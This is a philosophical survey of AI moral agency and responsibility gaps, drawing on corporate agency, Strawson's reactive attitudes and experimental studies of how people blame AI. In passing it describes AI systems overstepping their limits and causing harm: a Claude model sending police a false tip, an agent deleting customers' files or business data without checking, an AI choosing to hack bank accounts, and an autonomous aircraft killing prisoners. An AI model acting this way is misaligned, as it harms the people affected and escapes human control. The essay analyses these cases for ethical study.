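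Even a moral agent might be unsuitable for some decisions. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, argues that we sometimes have reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a non-conscious one, even though we have no reason to prefer one of two equally good human doctors. A non-conscious artificial agent would have no affective emotions and nobody could wrong it, and she thinks this matters in relationships and for some forms of responsibility. So an opponent of robot judges might be right even if robots can be moral agents, but would need an argument that doesn't deny their moral agency.

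Later work has mostly cited Semler's position or left the question open. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists her among several philosophers who have questioned the importance of consciousness for the moral standing or agency of AI systems. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) says that people can attribute moral ownership, in a social sense, to a system whether or not it is conscious, but leaves open whether full moral agency requires consciousness. The most direct objections are still older ones, such as those of Véliz, Baddorf and Madva.

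### Companies as responsible agents

Companies might be a real example of what Semler imagined, a responsible agent without experience. In 1987 a ferry called the *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. The philosopher Philip Pettit used the case to argue that people should sometimes hold a company itself responsible. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) extends the idea to AI.

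List does not think that a company is responsible just because blaming it would be convenient. If a hurricane destroys a town and no person is to blame, it does not follow that the hurricane is. A company must first be an agent that acts on beliefs and desires of its own. To be "fit to be held responsible", it must also meet three further conditions:

1. *Moral agency.* It can judge whether its options are right or wrong and respond appropriately to these judgements.
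2. *Knowledge.* It has the information it needs to make these judgements, or reasonable access to it.
3. *Control.* It has the control it needs to choose between its options.

A ferry company might have a safety committee that can declare a practice unacceptable and have it stopped. The company meets the first condition if the committee's verdicts actually change what its ships do. It meets the second if captains' reports about doors left open reach the committee. It meets the third if it can keep a ship in port and nobody is forcing it to send the ship out.

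Now suppose the company uses an AI system to decide when each ship may leave. The system would have to judge whether sailing was acceptable, including in situations nobody had foreseen, and act on its judgement. List describes two ways to build this ability. Engineers can program moral constraints into the system, which makes its behaviour easier to check in advance, but morality is very hard to write down. They can instead train it on examples of good decisions, which may bring it closer to human judgement but makes it harder to check. The system would also need information about the doors and the weather, and control over whether a ship leaves, which it would lack if a manager had locked it into approving every departure.

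The control condition in List's later work on free will is stricter, but neither version requires consciousness. He argues that agency can exist in biological, electronic or social hardware, and suggests that a company is an artificial intelligence made of people.

A company with no way of making moral judgements would fail the first condition, so the worst-run companies might escape responsibility because they are so badly run. List's answer is partly to use regulation to require powerful companies and AI systems in high-stakes settings to have suitable arrangements from the start. That might prevent the problem in future, but it does not show that a company without such arrangements was responsible.

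### The people inside the company

Companies are full of conscious people, so they may not be good evidence about machines that contain none. A defender of the consciousness requirement can say that a company responds to moral reasons only because its staff do.

List replies that a company's judgements are not simply those of its members. Suppose three directors must decide whether to fit a warning light that shows when a ship's doors are open. They agree they should fit it only if the danger is serious, the light would work, and the company can afford it.

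| | Is the danger serious? | Would the light work? | Can the company afford it? | Fit the light? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote only on whether to fit the light, they unanimously reject it, although each reason for fitting it has majority support. If they vote on the reasons and act on the results, the company fits a light that none of its directors thinks it should fit. List and Pettit have proved more general results, which show that a company cannot always adopt the majority view on each question and keep its judgements consistent.

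The company's decision is therefore distinct from the one any director would have made alone. But a conscious person cast each vote, so the example does not show that the company could have weighed the reasons if nobody in it had ever felt anything. List says what matters is whether people can challenge the organisation with moral reasons and get reasons back, which Pettit calls being "conversable". List adds that an AI system might achieve this by another mechanism, but he did not claim that any truly conversable AI system existed at the time. Today's language models discuss their reasons with users, though whether those reasons determined their behaviour is a separate question.

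List also acknowledges that people are part of a company, but usually only cause an AI system to exist and behave as it does. This makes the system more independent of people than a company is. It also means the system lacks a company's conscious members, who may be the reason a company can be a responsible agent.

Other philosophers reject the starting point. Baddorf argues that groups cannot be accountable because they are not conscious. Leffler (2023), in *Zombies incorporated*, calls companies "zombie agents" that mimic real ones, but thinks there are practical reasons for giving them a limited place in moral life. If companies were conscious, as Eric Schwitzgebel's work suggests some groups may be, they would not be examples of unfeeling agents. List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, tentatively argues that companies are not conscious, relying on a theory that ties consciousness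 to how tightly a system integrates information. A company's staff exchange far less information than the parts of a brain do.

If List is right about companies, something can be morally responsible without having experiences of its own. This counts against Himma, who thought that only a being with feelings could be a sensible target of blame. But List also needs an argument like Semler's to show that an agent could be responsible if neither it nor any of its parts had experiences.

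### Knowing that the action is one's own

Semler challenges her opponents to name another capacity that a moral agent needs and that requires consciousness. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller had already suggested a candidate, awareness of an action as one's own, although they do not claim that it requires consciousness. They think that AI systems could meet most of the usual conditions for responsibility but may lack this awareness. A system can detect that someone needs help, respond, predict the consequences, compare the alternatives and represent an action as right or wrong.

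Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller give the example of Marta, who thinks it is wrong to go to the cinema with COVID-19. She takes a new test that turns an infected person's nose a different colour. Because of the lighting in her room, she misses the change and goes out. A neighbour shouts that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. If Marta does not realise that the neighbour means her, she knows that Marta is doing something wrong but not that she herself is. They conclude that she is not responsible for going out with the disease.

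Philosophers call the missing thought a first-person or *de se* representation, one that represents its owner as itself. For example, an AI agent might read in a log that agent 7 is deleting customers' files, send a warning about agent 7, and carry on deleting files until it realises that it is agent 7. Giving it the label "agent 7" would not be enough, because it would still have to grasp that the label was its own.

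Adding more facts does not solve the problem. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller adapt an argument by David Lewis, in which two robots, C3PO and R2D2, know every fact about their surroundings that could be written in a book. They know that C3PO is talking and R2D2 is beeping, but neither can work out from this which robot it is. A person in the same position would immediately know which one she was, and one explanation is that she can feel herself talking.

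Some philosophers explain first-person representation by consciousness. If they are right, consciousness is necessary for moral responsibility, and Semler's list of capacities leaves it out. Others explain first-person representation without consciousness. Sebastián's theory is that it comes from the role certain states play in helping a system maintain itself, as living things do, and he and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why an AI system could not do this. Still others deny that first-person representation is a special kind of representation. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller leave the question open and say the answer depends on a theory nobody has yet.

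The robot example makes consciousness look more important than it is, because real robots have more than a book of facts. A robot that sends a command to its speaker and then hears the sound has information about which robot is talking, whether or not it feels anything. When agent 7 realises that the log is about itself, the most important change is that it can now stop. A system could connect a description to its own controls in this way without experience, though a philosopher who thinks that "I" gets its meaning from experience will say something is still missing.

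An agent also has to be aware of its action under the right description. A man who knows only that he is bending his finger does not know that he is firing a gun. Anthropic tentatively explained the false tip by saying that the model seemed only to be producing example content. If so, the model may not have represented the message as a tip that it was itself giving to the police. In that case, it would have had an excuse for giving the tip, even if it was capable of moral agency.

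## The case for starting from how people hold one another responsible

The philosophers in the previous sections disagree about what a moral agent needs, but nearly all of them list conditions and then check whether machines meet them. Others think this is the wrong place to begin. Because people blamed, thanked and forgave one another long before anyone had a theory of moral agency, these philosophers start from that practice and ask who can take part in it. In the case of Claude Haiku 4.5, they would ask whether people could sensibly resent it for the false tip, demand an explanation and perhaps forgive it, as they might with a person who had sent one.

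### Strawson and the reactive attitudes

The approach goes back to "Freedom and Resentment", a 1962 essay by the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson. If a woman treads on a man's hand by accident while trying to help him, it may hurt as much as if she had done it out of contempt. But he will resent the contemptuous act much more, because resentment is a response to her attitude towards him and not to the pain. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings "reactive attitudes", reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another. People feel indignation on someone else's behalf and guilt about their own conduct. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* contrasts these attitudes with frustration, relief and disappointment. A driver whose car won't start is frustrated, but she has no reason to resent the car.

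For Strawson, to hold someone responsible is largely to tend to have these attitudes towards them. Some pleas soften resentment by excusing the act, for example that the woman didn't see the man's hand. Others concern the woman herself. The Open University's notes on the essay divide these into cases where someone is temporarily not fully responsible and cases where they are not fully responsible because of who or how they are, as with a child or an addict. In the second kind of case, people take what Strawson called the objective attitude, seeing the person as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". The objective attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude.

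Strawson was answering people who feared that nobody is responsible if earlier causes determine everything. He replied that determinism would not show that everyone is a child or that nobody acts out of malice, so it gives no reason to take the objective attitude towards everyone. Some readers think he also argues that people are psychologically unable to give up the reactive attitudes, while others think he argues that nobody can judge a whole practice using ideas that the practice itself supplies. McGeer (2014) also reads the essay as partly consequentialist, with the effects of holding people responsible helping to justify the practice.

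These readings have different implications for AI. If people cannot help resenting one another, that is no reason to start resenting machines. If the effects of holding one another responsible matter, people could ask whether holding machines responsible would do any good.

AI developers mostly take the objective attitude towards their systems. Anthropic's response to the false tip is an example, and developers themselves say that models are "trained". Strawson's account shows what the alternative would be, but it doesn't avoid every question about minds, because anyone who resents a model for lying assumes that it meant to deceive, or at least that it didn't care.

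### A different question

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) argue that philosophers should stop asking what makes something a moral agent and whether machines qualify. Most of the literature they review contrasts a "standard" view of moral agency with a "functionalist" one. The standard view, which they attribute to Johnson among others, requires rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness. The functionalist view, which Floridi and Sanders hold, requires only the right kinds of behaviour.

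One of Behdadi and Munthe's complaints is that the debate is confused. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson think a machine can do right or wrong without being morally responsible, as long as it can act correctly and cite an acceptable principle for its actions. Bernd Stahl holds almost the reverse, that a machine might be responsible without being a moral agent, because calling it responsible serves some social goal. Other writers have added "surrogate agency", "quasi-responsibility" and "virtual" moral agency. Behdadi and Munthe doubt that all these writers are discussing the same thing, and suspect that the writers disagree less than they think. Semler lists eight meanings of "moral agent", which suggests that the doubt is justified.

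They also complain that the debate doesn't help anyone who has to make a decision. They rely on a proposal by Linda Johansson, who allows that moral agency may require beliefs, desires and perhaps consciousness. Because nobody observes these directly in other people either, she thinks we should treat anything that shows the usual outward signs as if it had them. Suppose a hospital robot shows all the signs. A functionalist will call it a moral agent. A defender of the standard view who accepts Johansson's rule will say that it may not be one but that the staff should treat it as one, so both views lead the staff to act the same way.

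This works only if defenders of the standard view accept the rule, and many have a good reason not to. A language model has learned from a great deal of human writing, so it may show the same outward signs as a person for a different reason. Behdadi and Munthe also defend the rule on moral grounds, arguing that it's better to include some beings that are not moral agents than to exclude some that are. But Véliz's worry that a machine's makers may escape blame is a moral argument against the rule.

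Instead, they would ask how far and in what ways AI systems should take part in practices where people normally assume that participants are responsible. The answer could vary by practice. A hospital that uses an AI system to recommend doses might want it to explain its errors at the weekly review, but still not let a doctor excuse a mistake by saying that the system told her to do it. To decide, people would consider how valuable the system's work is, whom it might harm, and how working with it would change the way they treat one another. Behdadi and Munthe compare very advanced machines to children, whom adults hold responsible for more as they grow up. They also mention Sven Nyholm's suggestion that people and machines who work together might share responsibility. Behdadi and Munthe say that all this can be discussed "without ever using the term 'moral agent'".

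Proponents of this approach admit that it faces a "demarcation problem". Any criterion that includes all the human beings who belong in the practice of holding one another responsible may also include some machines that don't. The same problem is notorious in debates about which animals matter morally. It seems less serious here, because an infant loses no protection when people decline to blame her. But it remains a problem for adults. A man with a mild intellectual disability may find it insulting if nobody ever holds anything against him, because it means that they are not treating him as one of them.

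Dropping the term "moral agent" leaves the old disagreement about desert unresolved. As with the Extension Argument, critics will object that blaming the hospital's system might be useful without being deserved. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether people should also hold infants responsible whenever it would be socially useful, and they accept that anyone who sets desert aside needs to argue for doing so. To make that argument, they might well have to explain what a being must be like to deserve blame, which is close to the question they wanted to drop.

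### Appearances and relations

Coeckelbergh reached a similar position by thinking about how people recognise one another as moral agents. People judge this by how others look, talk and behave, and in 2009 he proposed that they could ascribe "virtual" moral agency and responsibility to machines on the same basis. According to Behdadi and Munthe, he defends doing so because of the social goals it serves, and has suggested giving machines artificial versions of guilt, remorse and pride to help them learn.

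Appearances matter morally even when they mislead. If a care robot seems sorry for dropping a patient, the patient may forgive it and never complain to the company that failed to maintain it. This is a reason to pay attention to how robots appear, but it doesn't show that a robot that seems responsible is responsible.

Ten years later, in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) still granted that advanced AI can look like a responsible agent, but he assumed for the sake of argument that only humans can be one. He left open whether the reason is metaphysical or "simply a matter of social convention". He was more interested in the people to whom a responsible agent must answer. He thinks anyone affected by a decision may demand reasons for it, and that the people who use AI must be able to give them. In the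 Philadelphia case, Anthropic would have to answer to the police and the victim's family whether or not the model is a moral agent.

David Gunkel is the best-known defender of a relational view. Most philosophers first ask what a being is like and then decide how to treat it, but Gunkel reverses the order. Drawing on Emmanuel Levinas, he argues that people encounter others and have to respond before they know what those others are like inside, and that moral standing depends on these relations rather than on a being's properties. For example, a family gives its dog a name and a place in the home without first studying its brain. Gunkel applies this view mainly to moral patients, but Coeckelbergh also cites him for the idea that responsibility could be spread across a network of humans and machines.

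An obvious objection is that people have often related to others very badly. Slave owners did not treat the people they enslaved as equals, and this was an error about those people, not just a different way of relating to them. Gunkel can reply that lists of properties have an equally bad record, since people have used them to deny that animals feel pain and that women can reason. This is a good reason to distrust such lists, but reformers corrected them partly by showing that animals do feel pain and women can reason.

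Starting from human practice doesn't always favour machines. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that being answerable is a position people give one another in the practice of asking for and giving reasons, rather than a capacity. Someone who asserts something in a meeting can be challenged, has to defend or withdraw it, and loses credibility if she cannot. Fenoglio thinks a language model's statements enter such exchanges without committing the model to anything, because the humans do all the assessing and bear all the consequences. He claims this holds however capable models become.

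But if people confer the position, it is hard to see why they couldn't confer it on a machine. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might do so. His argument therefore shows that performing well on tests cannot give a model a place in the practice, but it does not show that a model can never have one.

### Whom people blame

Psychologists have tested whether people already treat AI systems as responsible. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Lima, Cha and colleagues described harmful actions in medicine or war to 3,315 US residents. Each participant read about an AI program, a robot or a human, either supervised or completely autonomous. On a four-point scale from 0 to 3, participants rated machines 1.48 on average for responsibility and 1.42 for deserved punishment, compared with 2.34 and 2.41 for humans. Yet they rated the machines'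 awareness of what they were doing at only 0.54, compared with 1.92 for humans.

The participants also doubted that punishing a machine would achieve much. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average rating was −0.89 for the idea that punishment would serve as retribution and −0.75 for the idea that it would deter the machine. They opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay a fine. But they thought machines could learn from their wrongful actions (0.55). A smaller, demographically representative sample of 244 people gave similar answers.

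The data give little support to the idea that participants just meant "correct" when they said "punish", which would amount to taking the objective attitude. Participants who thought machines could reform were no more willing to punish them, while those who believed in retribution or deterrence were somewhat more willing.

Blame also depends on who made the decision. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told about 160 people in the UK and US a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. They varied how much the system decided for itself, and participants rated blame from 0 to 100:

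| Who decided what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chose both the aim and the hacking | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Participants mostly blamed whoever had chosen the hacking, much as they might with two people. But when the researchers swapped the roles, participants saw the human as the greater cause, even when the human and the AI did the same thing. Adding the developer to the story reduced the causal role participants gave the user but not the one they gave the AI.

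In the newest of these experiments, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors. Each judged two of four cases and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI system, and the system itself. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 36% gave the system some fault in at least one. One juror gave it 65% of the fault because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were barely more likely to blame the system in the case, with correlations of about 0.1.

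The researchers then told the jurors that the system was not a legal person and could bear no fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. One juror had first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The same juror now assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The victim's share more than doubled, although the juror had learned nothing new about the victim. Scaling up the three human shares in proportion would have raised it to about 12%. In 26 of the 95 comparable cases, the victim, the user or both received noticeably more than proportional scaling would have given them.

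Whether people blame machines more than humans depends on the comparison. *Road rage against the machine* cites recent research suggesting that people blame intelligent machines more for the same harm, but Lima and colleagues found the opposite in their scenarios. Nguyen and colleagues note a similar split in studies of self-driving cars.

### Blaming the AI for one's own wrongs

People also judge these cases differently when they imagine being at fault themselves. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) reports three experiments with 1,259 people in total. In the first, 391 Americans imagined that either they or someone called Alex had put a Tesla into its "Assertive" mode, after which it hit a pedestrian. On a scale from −50 (very bad) to 50 (very good), the average judgment was −32.6 when participants imagined themselves as the owner and −36.0 when the owner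 was Alex. Participants who imagined themselves as the owner also rated the car as slightly more capable of perceiving and acting for itself, at 3.9 out of 7 instead of 3.5.

The second experiment, with 587 people, produced a clearer result. Participants imagined that they or another person had divided $10 with a stranger and kept $8, after an AI adviser called Delphi had said that this division was either ethical or unethical. When Delphi had approved, participants judged themselves much more leniently than the other person (−11.6 against −20.8). When Delphi had disapproved, they judged themselves more harshly (−18.2 against −12.9). The third experiment, with 281 people, compared how participants judged people of their own gender and people of the other gender. Participants favoured their own gender only when Delphi had approved of the selfish choice.

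Dong and Bocian conclude that people shift responsibility to AI for their own wrongs but not for other people's. Their evidence is a little indirect. In the first experiment they measured how capable the car seemed, as a stand-in for its responsibility, and in the second they varied Delphi's advice. Someone who follows bad advice may also have a real excuse, but it should excuse a stranger just as much, and the participants did not apply it equally.

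### A moral Turing test

If appearances are what count, we need to know how AI systems appear when they talk about right and wrong. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version of Turing's test, in which judges try to tell a machine's moral answers from a human's. They noticed that a machine could fail by giving answers that were too good, so they also suggested a comparative version, in which judges say which answers are morally better.

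Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both versions in a simplified form, without conversation. They collected explanations of why ten acts were or were not wrong. Some acts were serious, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and others only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The human explanations were the best of those from 68 philosophy undergraduates, and the others were the first answers GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, gave to the same questions. The analysis covered 286 US adults, who compared the explanations in pairs without knowing that a machine had written some of them.

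Participants rated GPT-4's explanations as more intelligent, rational, fair and trustworthy than the students', and their author as more virtuous and a better person. Ratings for compassion did not differ significantly. The preference for GPT-4 was consistent but not overwhelming. On a scale from −10 (always preferring GPT-4) to 10 (always preferring the students), the average was −2.96 for intelligence and −1.17 for virtue. Only seven participants guessed that a machine had written some of the explanations.

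GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the other one. Once the researchers revealed that a computer had written one explanation in each pair, 80% of participants correctly identified the computer's explanation more than half the time. Many said they had noticed its choice of words or the length of its answers, and the quality of its explanations may also have helped them identify it.

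This is a problem for anyone who thinks that appearing to be a moral agent is enough. The participants called the author of a few paragraphs a better person without knowing anything about how it behaved. A student who copied half of an excellent essay about honesty would get the same praise from readers who didn't know. The test measures how well someone explains why other people's acts are wrong, but people normally want to know much more than that before they trust anyone.

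### Being blamed and being to blame

In 1386 a court in Falaise, Normandy, had a sow hanged for killing a child. Some people may have been furious with the sow, but it wasn't to blame. Similarly, AI systems aren't necessarily to blame just because some people blame them.

The experiments give reasons for caution. An AI system's responsibility for a crash cannot depend on whether the person judging it owns the car. People may also use the word "responsible" without meaning anything moral. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy found that people gave a share of responsibility to an AI-powered warning system in a car but not to a mechanical one, although they considered both mere tools. Aharoni and colleagues' participants tended to think that AI systems should be held responsible for the information they share, but that a computer was unlikely ever to become conscious. Some may have thought that responsibility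 doesn't require consciousness, and others may only have meant that somebody should monitor what these systems say.

Philosophers who start from practice can reply that the practice has its own standards, which let people criticise one another for blaming the wrong target, and that they never meant majority opinion to settle the matter. The townspeople of Falaise knew that one shouldn't blame a baby for knocking over a candle, and by that standard they should have spared the sow. The juror who more than doubled the victim's share of the fault should have been able to say what the victim had done to deserve it.

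This is a good reply, but it brings back some of the questions the approach was meant to avoid. By Strawson's standards, people should not hold a being responsible if it cannot show good or ill will, or cannot take part in ordinary relationships. To apply those standards to a language model, one has to know whether it has anything like a will and whether its apologies affect what it does next. These are questions about intentions and responsiveness to reasons. It is less clear that the question of consciousness returns too, because Strawson's standards refer to how people regard one another, and philosophers still disagree about whether a being without feelings can regard anyone in any way.

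The experiments are more useful for Behdadi and Munthe's question, because they give some idea of what would happen if people treated AI systems as responsible. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports an experiment with about a hundred participants. The researchers led some of them to see more of a mind in an AI system, and those participants held the system more responsible for a wrong and the company less responsible. Both effects were small and only just reached statistical significance on a one-tailed test, which is the more lenient kind. If larger studies confirm these effects, the results will support Timaite and Castelle's warning that companies may gain from presenting their models as agents.

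## Who answers when an AI system does harm

When a hammer breaks a window, people blame whoever swung it, or the manufacturer if the head flew off. Some philosophers think that when the tool is an AI system, there may be nobody who deserves the blame, because nobody had enough control over it.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the problem its name. He begins with ordinary machines and household objects. If a woman uses a candle in the normal way and burns her house down, she is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. Instructions, even unwritten ones, tell her what the candle will do and so give her control over it. Matthias argues that machines that learn upset this arrangement:

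1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose what to do in the light of them.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on, so its manufacturer cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Its operator cannot do so either.
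4. For some of what such machines do, it is therefore unjust to hold anyone responsible.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. Society must therefore find a way to deal with harms for which nobody is responsible.

Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that learn where people will be waiting. One day they leave an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the average waiting time will approach the minimum, but not that the lifts will never strand anyone, because learning by trial and error involves making errors.

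Today's language models fit this description imperfectly, because most stop learning, in Matthias's sense, when training ends. But their developers still cannot foresee everything a model will do in new situations, so they face much the same difficulty.

Someone who cannot control what a machine does may still have controlled the decision to sell it or switch it on. Matthias partly acknowledges this weakness in his argument. In a footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

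It is also unclear why the executive's wasted half-hour is a responsibility gap and not just an accident. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars with a twenty-minute delay and loses it in a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, the public pays for the loss, and this seems to raise no moral problem. Da Silva's survey *Responsibility Gaps* (2024) explains that finding a gap requires a case in which people firmly believe that somebody ought to be responsible.

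Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, offers one. An aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow considers whom to blame:

- *The programmers* may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. If it learns and chooses for itself, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
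- *The officer who sent the aircraft* would be responsible for an artillery shell that landed in the wrong place, because he accepted that risk when he gave the order to fire. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the army would be punishing him for a choice he did not make.
- *The aircraft* could be responsible only if people could punish it. Punishment requires suffering, and the suffering must be real enough that people would owe the machine something if it turned out to be innocent.

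Sparrow thinks an army can fight justly only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths it causes. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but not mature enough to bear the blame. He concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

The comparison may work against Sparrow, since most people would blame an officer who gave a child a gun. He also can't excuse the officer just because the aircraft is unpredictable, since shells are unpredictable too. His argument requires the aircraft to have made a choice in some fuller sense, and he admits that this sense remains "somewhat mysterious". If Keshet is right that AI systems never choose anything, the aircraft is like a very complicated shell, and the officer is responsible for what it hits. Sparrow's responsibility gap therefore depends on whether AI systems can make choices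 in this fuller sense, which is one of the difficult problems.

### The retribution gap

John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, separates the question of who should pay from the question of whom to punish. He thinks the law can solve the first. It can make companies pay for harm they could not have foreseen, make one party pay for what another does, or compensate victims from an insurance fund. Punishment is harder to arrange:

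1. When people suffer harm, they look for a culprit who deserves punishment, and many philosophers think they are right to do so.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more harm.
3. People will therefore look for culprits among the robots and those who make them.
4. The robots lack the mental capacities needed to deserve punishment. Their makers will often not have intended the harm, or been reckless or grossly negligent about it.
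5. People will therefore want to punish somebody when nobody deserves it.

Danaher supports the first step with psychological research. People will punish those who break a group's rules even when they lose something by doing so. They tend to match the punishment to how blameworthy the offender was, even if they say its purpose is deterrence.

Someone who believes in giving people what they deserve could reply that no gap exists, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this point about desert, but he worries about what people will do with a desire to punish that has no proper target, especially that they will find scapegoats. When the mock jurors studied by Nguyen and colleagues could no longer blame the AI system, they did something like this, shifting some of its share of the fault to the victim. Companies might also exploit the desire by building robots that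 look human, so that customers get angry with the robot and forget its maker.

Danaher adds that even makers who are partly at fault will often deserve too little blame to match the harm. That is true, but it is also true of harms that don't involve robots. A driver who glances at her phone is equally careless whether she kills a cyclist or gets home safely. People find this uncomfortable, but they do not usually conclude that someone else must be guilty.

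### Taking a risk with a machine

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* denies that a lack of control creates a responsibility gap. The chapter, published by Cambridge University Press in 2025, gives the example of a man with epilepsy who has a seizure while driving and injures a cyclist. He had no control of the car when it hit her, but he is responsible because he knew he might have a seizure, weighed this against his wish to drive, and decided to drive.

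The chapter treats the owner of a self-driving car and the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon in the same way. Both know, or ought to know, the kinds of harm the machine can do, and they choose to use it anyway, without knowing when it will go wrong or whom it will hurt.

This is a good answer to Matthias, because it locates the missing control at an earlier time. But the chapter goes too far in holding that whoever takes a risk is responsible for the result. Every driver knows she might hit somebody, yet hardly anyone thinks a careful driver deserves punishment if a child runs out from behind a parked van and she cannot stop. The man with epilepsy differs from her because he took an unreasonable risk. So the owner of a self-driving car is to blame for a crash if using the car was unreasonable. If using it was safer than driving himself, he made the more careful choice, and perhaps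 nobody is to blame.

An ordinary crash leaves no more of a responsibility gap than the loss of the vehicle on Mars does. Sparrow's aircraft is different only if its action was more like a murder than a malfunction.

The chapter concedes that a responsibility gap may exist when nobody could have foreseen the harm, but argues that even this need not be terrible, because blame has purposes that people can achieve in other ways. Engineers can repair the machine to keep the harm from recurring, and a funeral can show that the dead person mattered. Sparrow thinks the family is also owed an explanation of why the person died, which a funeral does not provide.

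### Too many people to ask

Maximilian Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) builds a theory of responsibility around answering for harm. Kiener argues that when an AI system does harm, there is usually an abundance of responsibility, because many people have to answer for it.

On his account, a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused or helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did nothing wrong. His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver hit the child and, like all drivers, had an obligation to guard against hitting people, so the parents may ask him to tell them what happened, assure them that he was careful and acknowledge his part in it.

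Kiener argues that the driver bears some responsibility, although many philosophers would say he bears none because the accident does not reflect any judgement of his. The argument starts from an idea of the legal philosopher John Gardner. A father who has a reason to take his children to the beach today, and doesn't, still has that reason afterwards, so he should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver still has an obligation to keep pedestrians safe after the accident, and the closest he can now come to meeting it includes answering to the parents. Telling them that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him would insult them.

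Kiener then imagines Carol, who designs software for a self-driving car, and Dan, who owns one. The software speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener thinks Carol, Dan and any testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed must each answer for the whole crash.

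Kiener's verdict changes when the fault in Carol's work is only a backup cause. Suppose a glitch in Dan's settings makes the car speed up, but a fault in Carol's safety system would have done so otherwise. Kiener says only Dan is answerable, because only his settings caused the crash. This may be right about the crash, but any competent investigator would also want Carol to explain the fault in her system before it caused a crash too.

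When many people have contributed to a harm, demanding answers from all of them is impractical, and picking out a few is arbitrary. Kiener suggests that someone suitable should volunteer to answer for it. Others can then hold that person answerable without treating her unfairly, because she has given them permission.

If moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame, though, the responsibility Kiener finds in abundance is of another kind, since nobody should blame the lorry driver. Kiener replies by asking what purpose further blame would serve once everyone who contributed has answered and anyone the inquiry finds at fault has been blamed. It is hard to think of one for lorry accidents, but easier in Sparrow's case. The programmers and the officer would each tell the dead soldiers' families that they had taken every care, and the families would still have nobody to answer for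 the decision to kill prisoners.

### Many hands

In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the responsibility gap is one of two older problems, depending on what kind of agent an AI system is. According to Llorca Albareda's 2024 summary of the argument, if AI systems cannot be responsible, whether or not they count as moral agents in a weaker sense, the task is to divide responsibility among the people who contributed to the harm. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. If AI systems can be responsible, the question is whether a system and the people around it are responsible as a group, much as List thinks a company can be.

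The sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* is the usual example of the problem of many hands. According to the Cambridge chapter, a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the designers had not fitted a warning light for the captain. It was hard to work out how much blame each deserved, but there was no responsibility gap, because several people were at fault.

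Many failures of AI systems are probably examples of the problem of many hands, in which each person involved has done something wrong, or at least a little careless. Matthias's argument is about cases where everyone took reasonable care, so no one is to blame.

Even when only one person develops an AI system, we can still ask whether she is to blame for the harm it does. Imagine an inventor who builds and trains a robot dog alone, tests it thoroughly and lets it run around her flat. The dog learns that galloping saves its battery, as in one of Matthias's examples, and knocks over a visiting child. Llorca Albareda could reply that the inventor must have used other people's software and data. She probably did, but that would support the reply only if those people were at fault.

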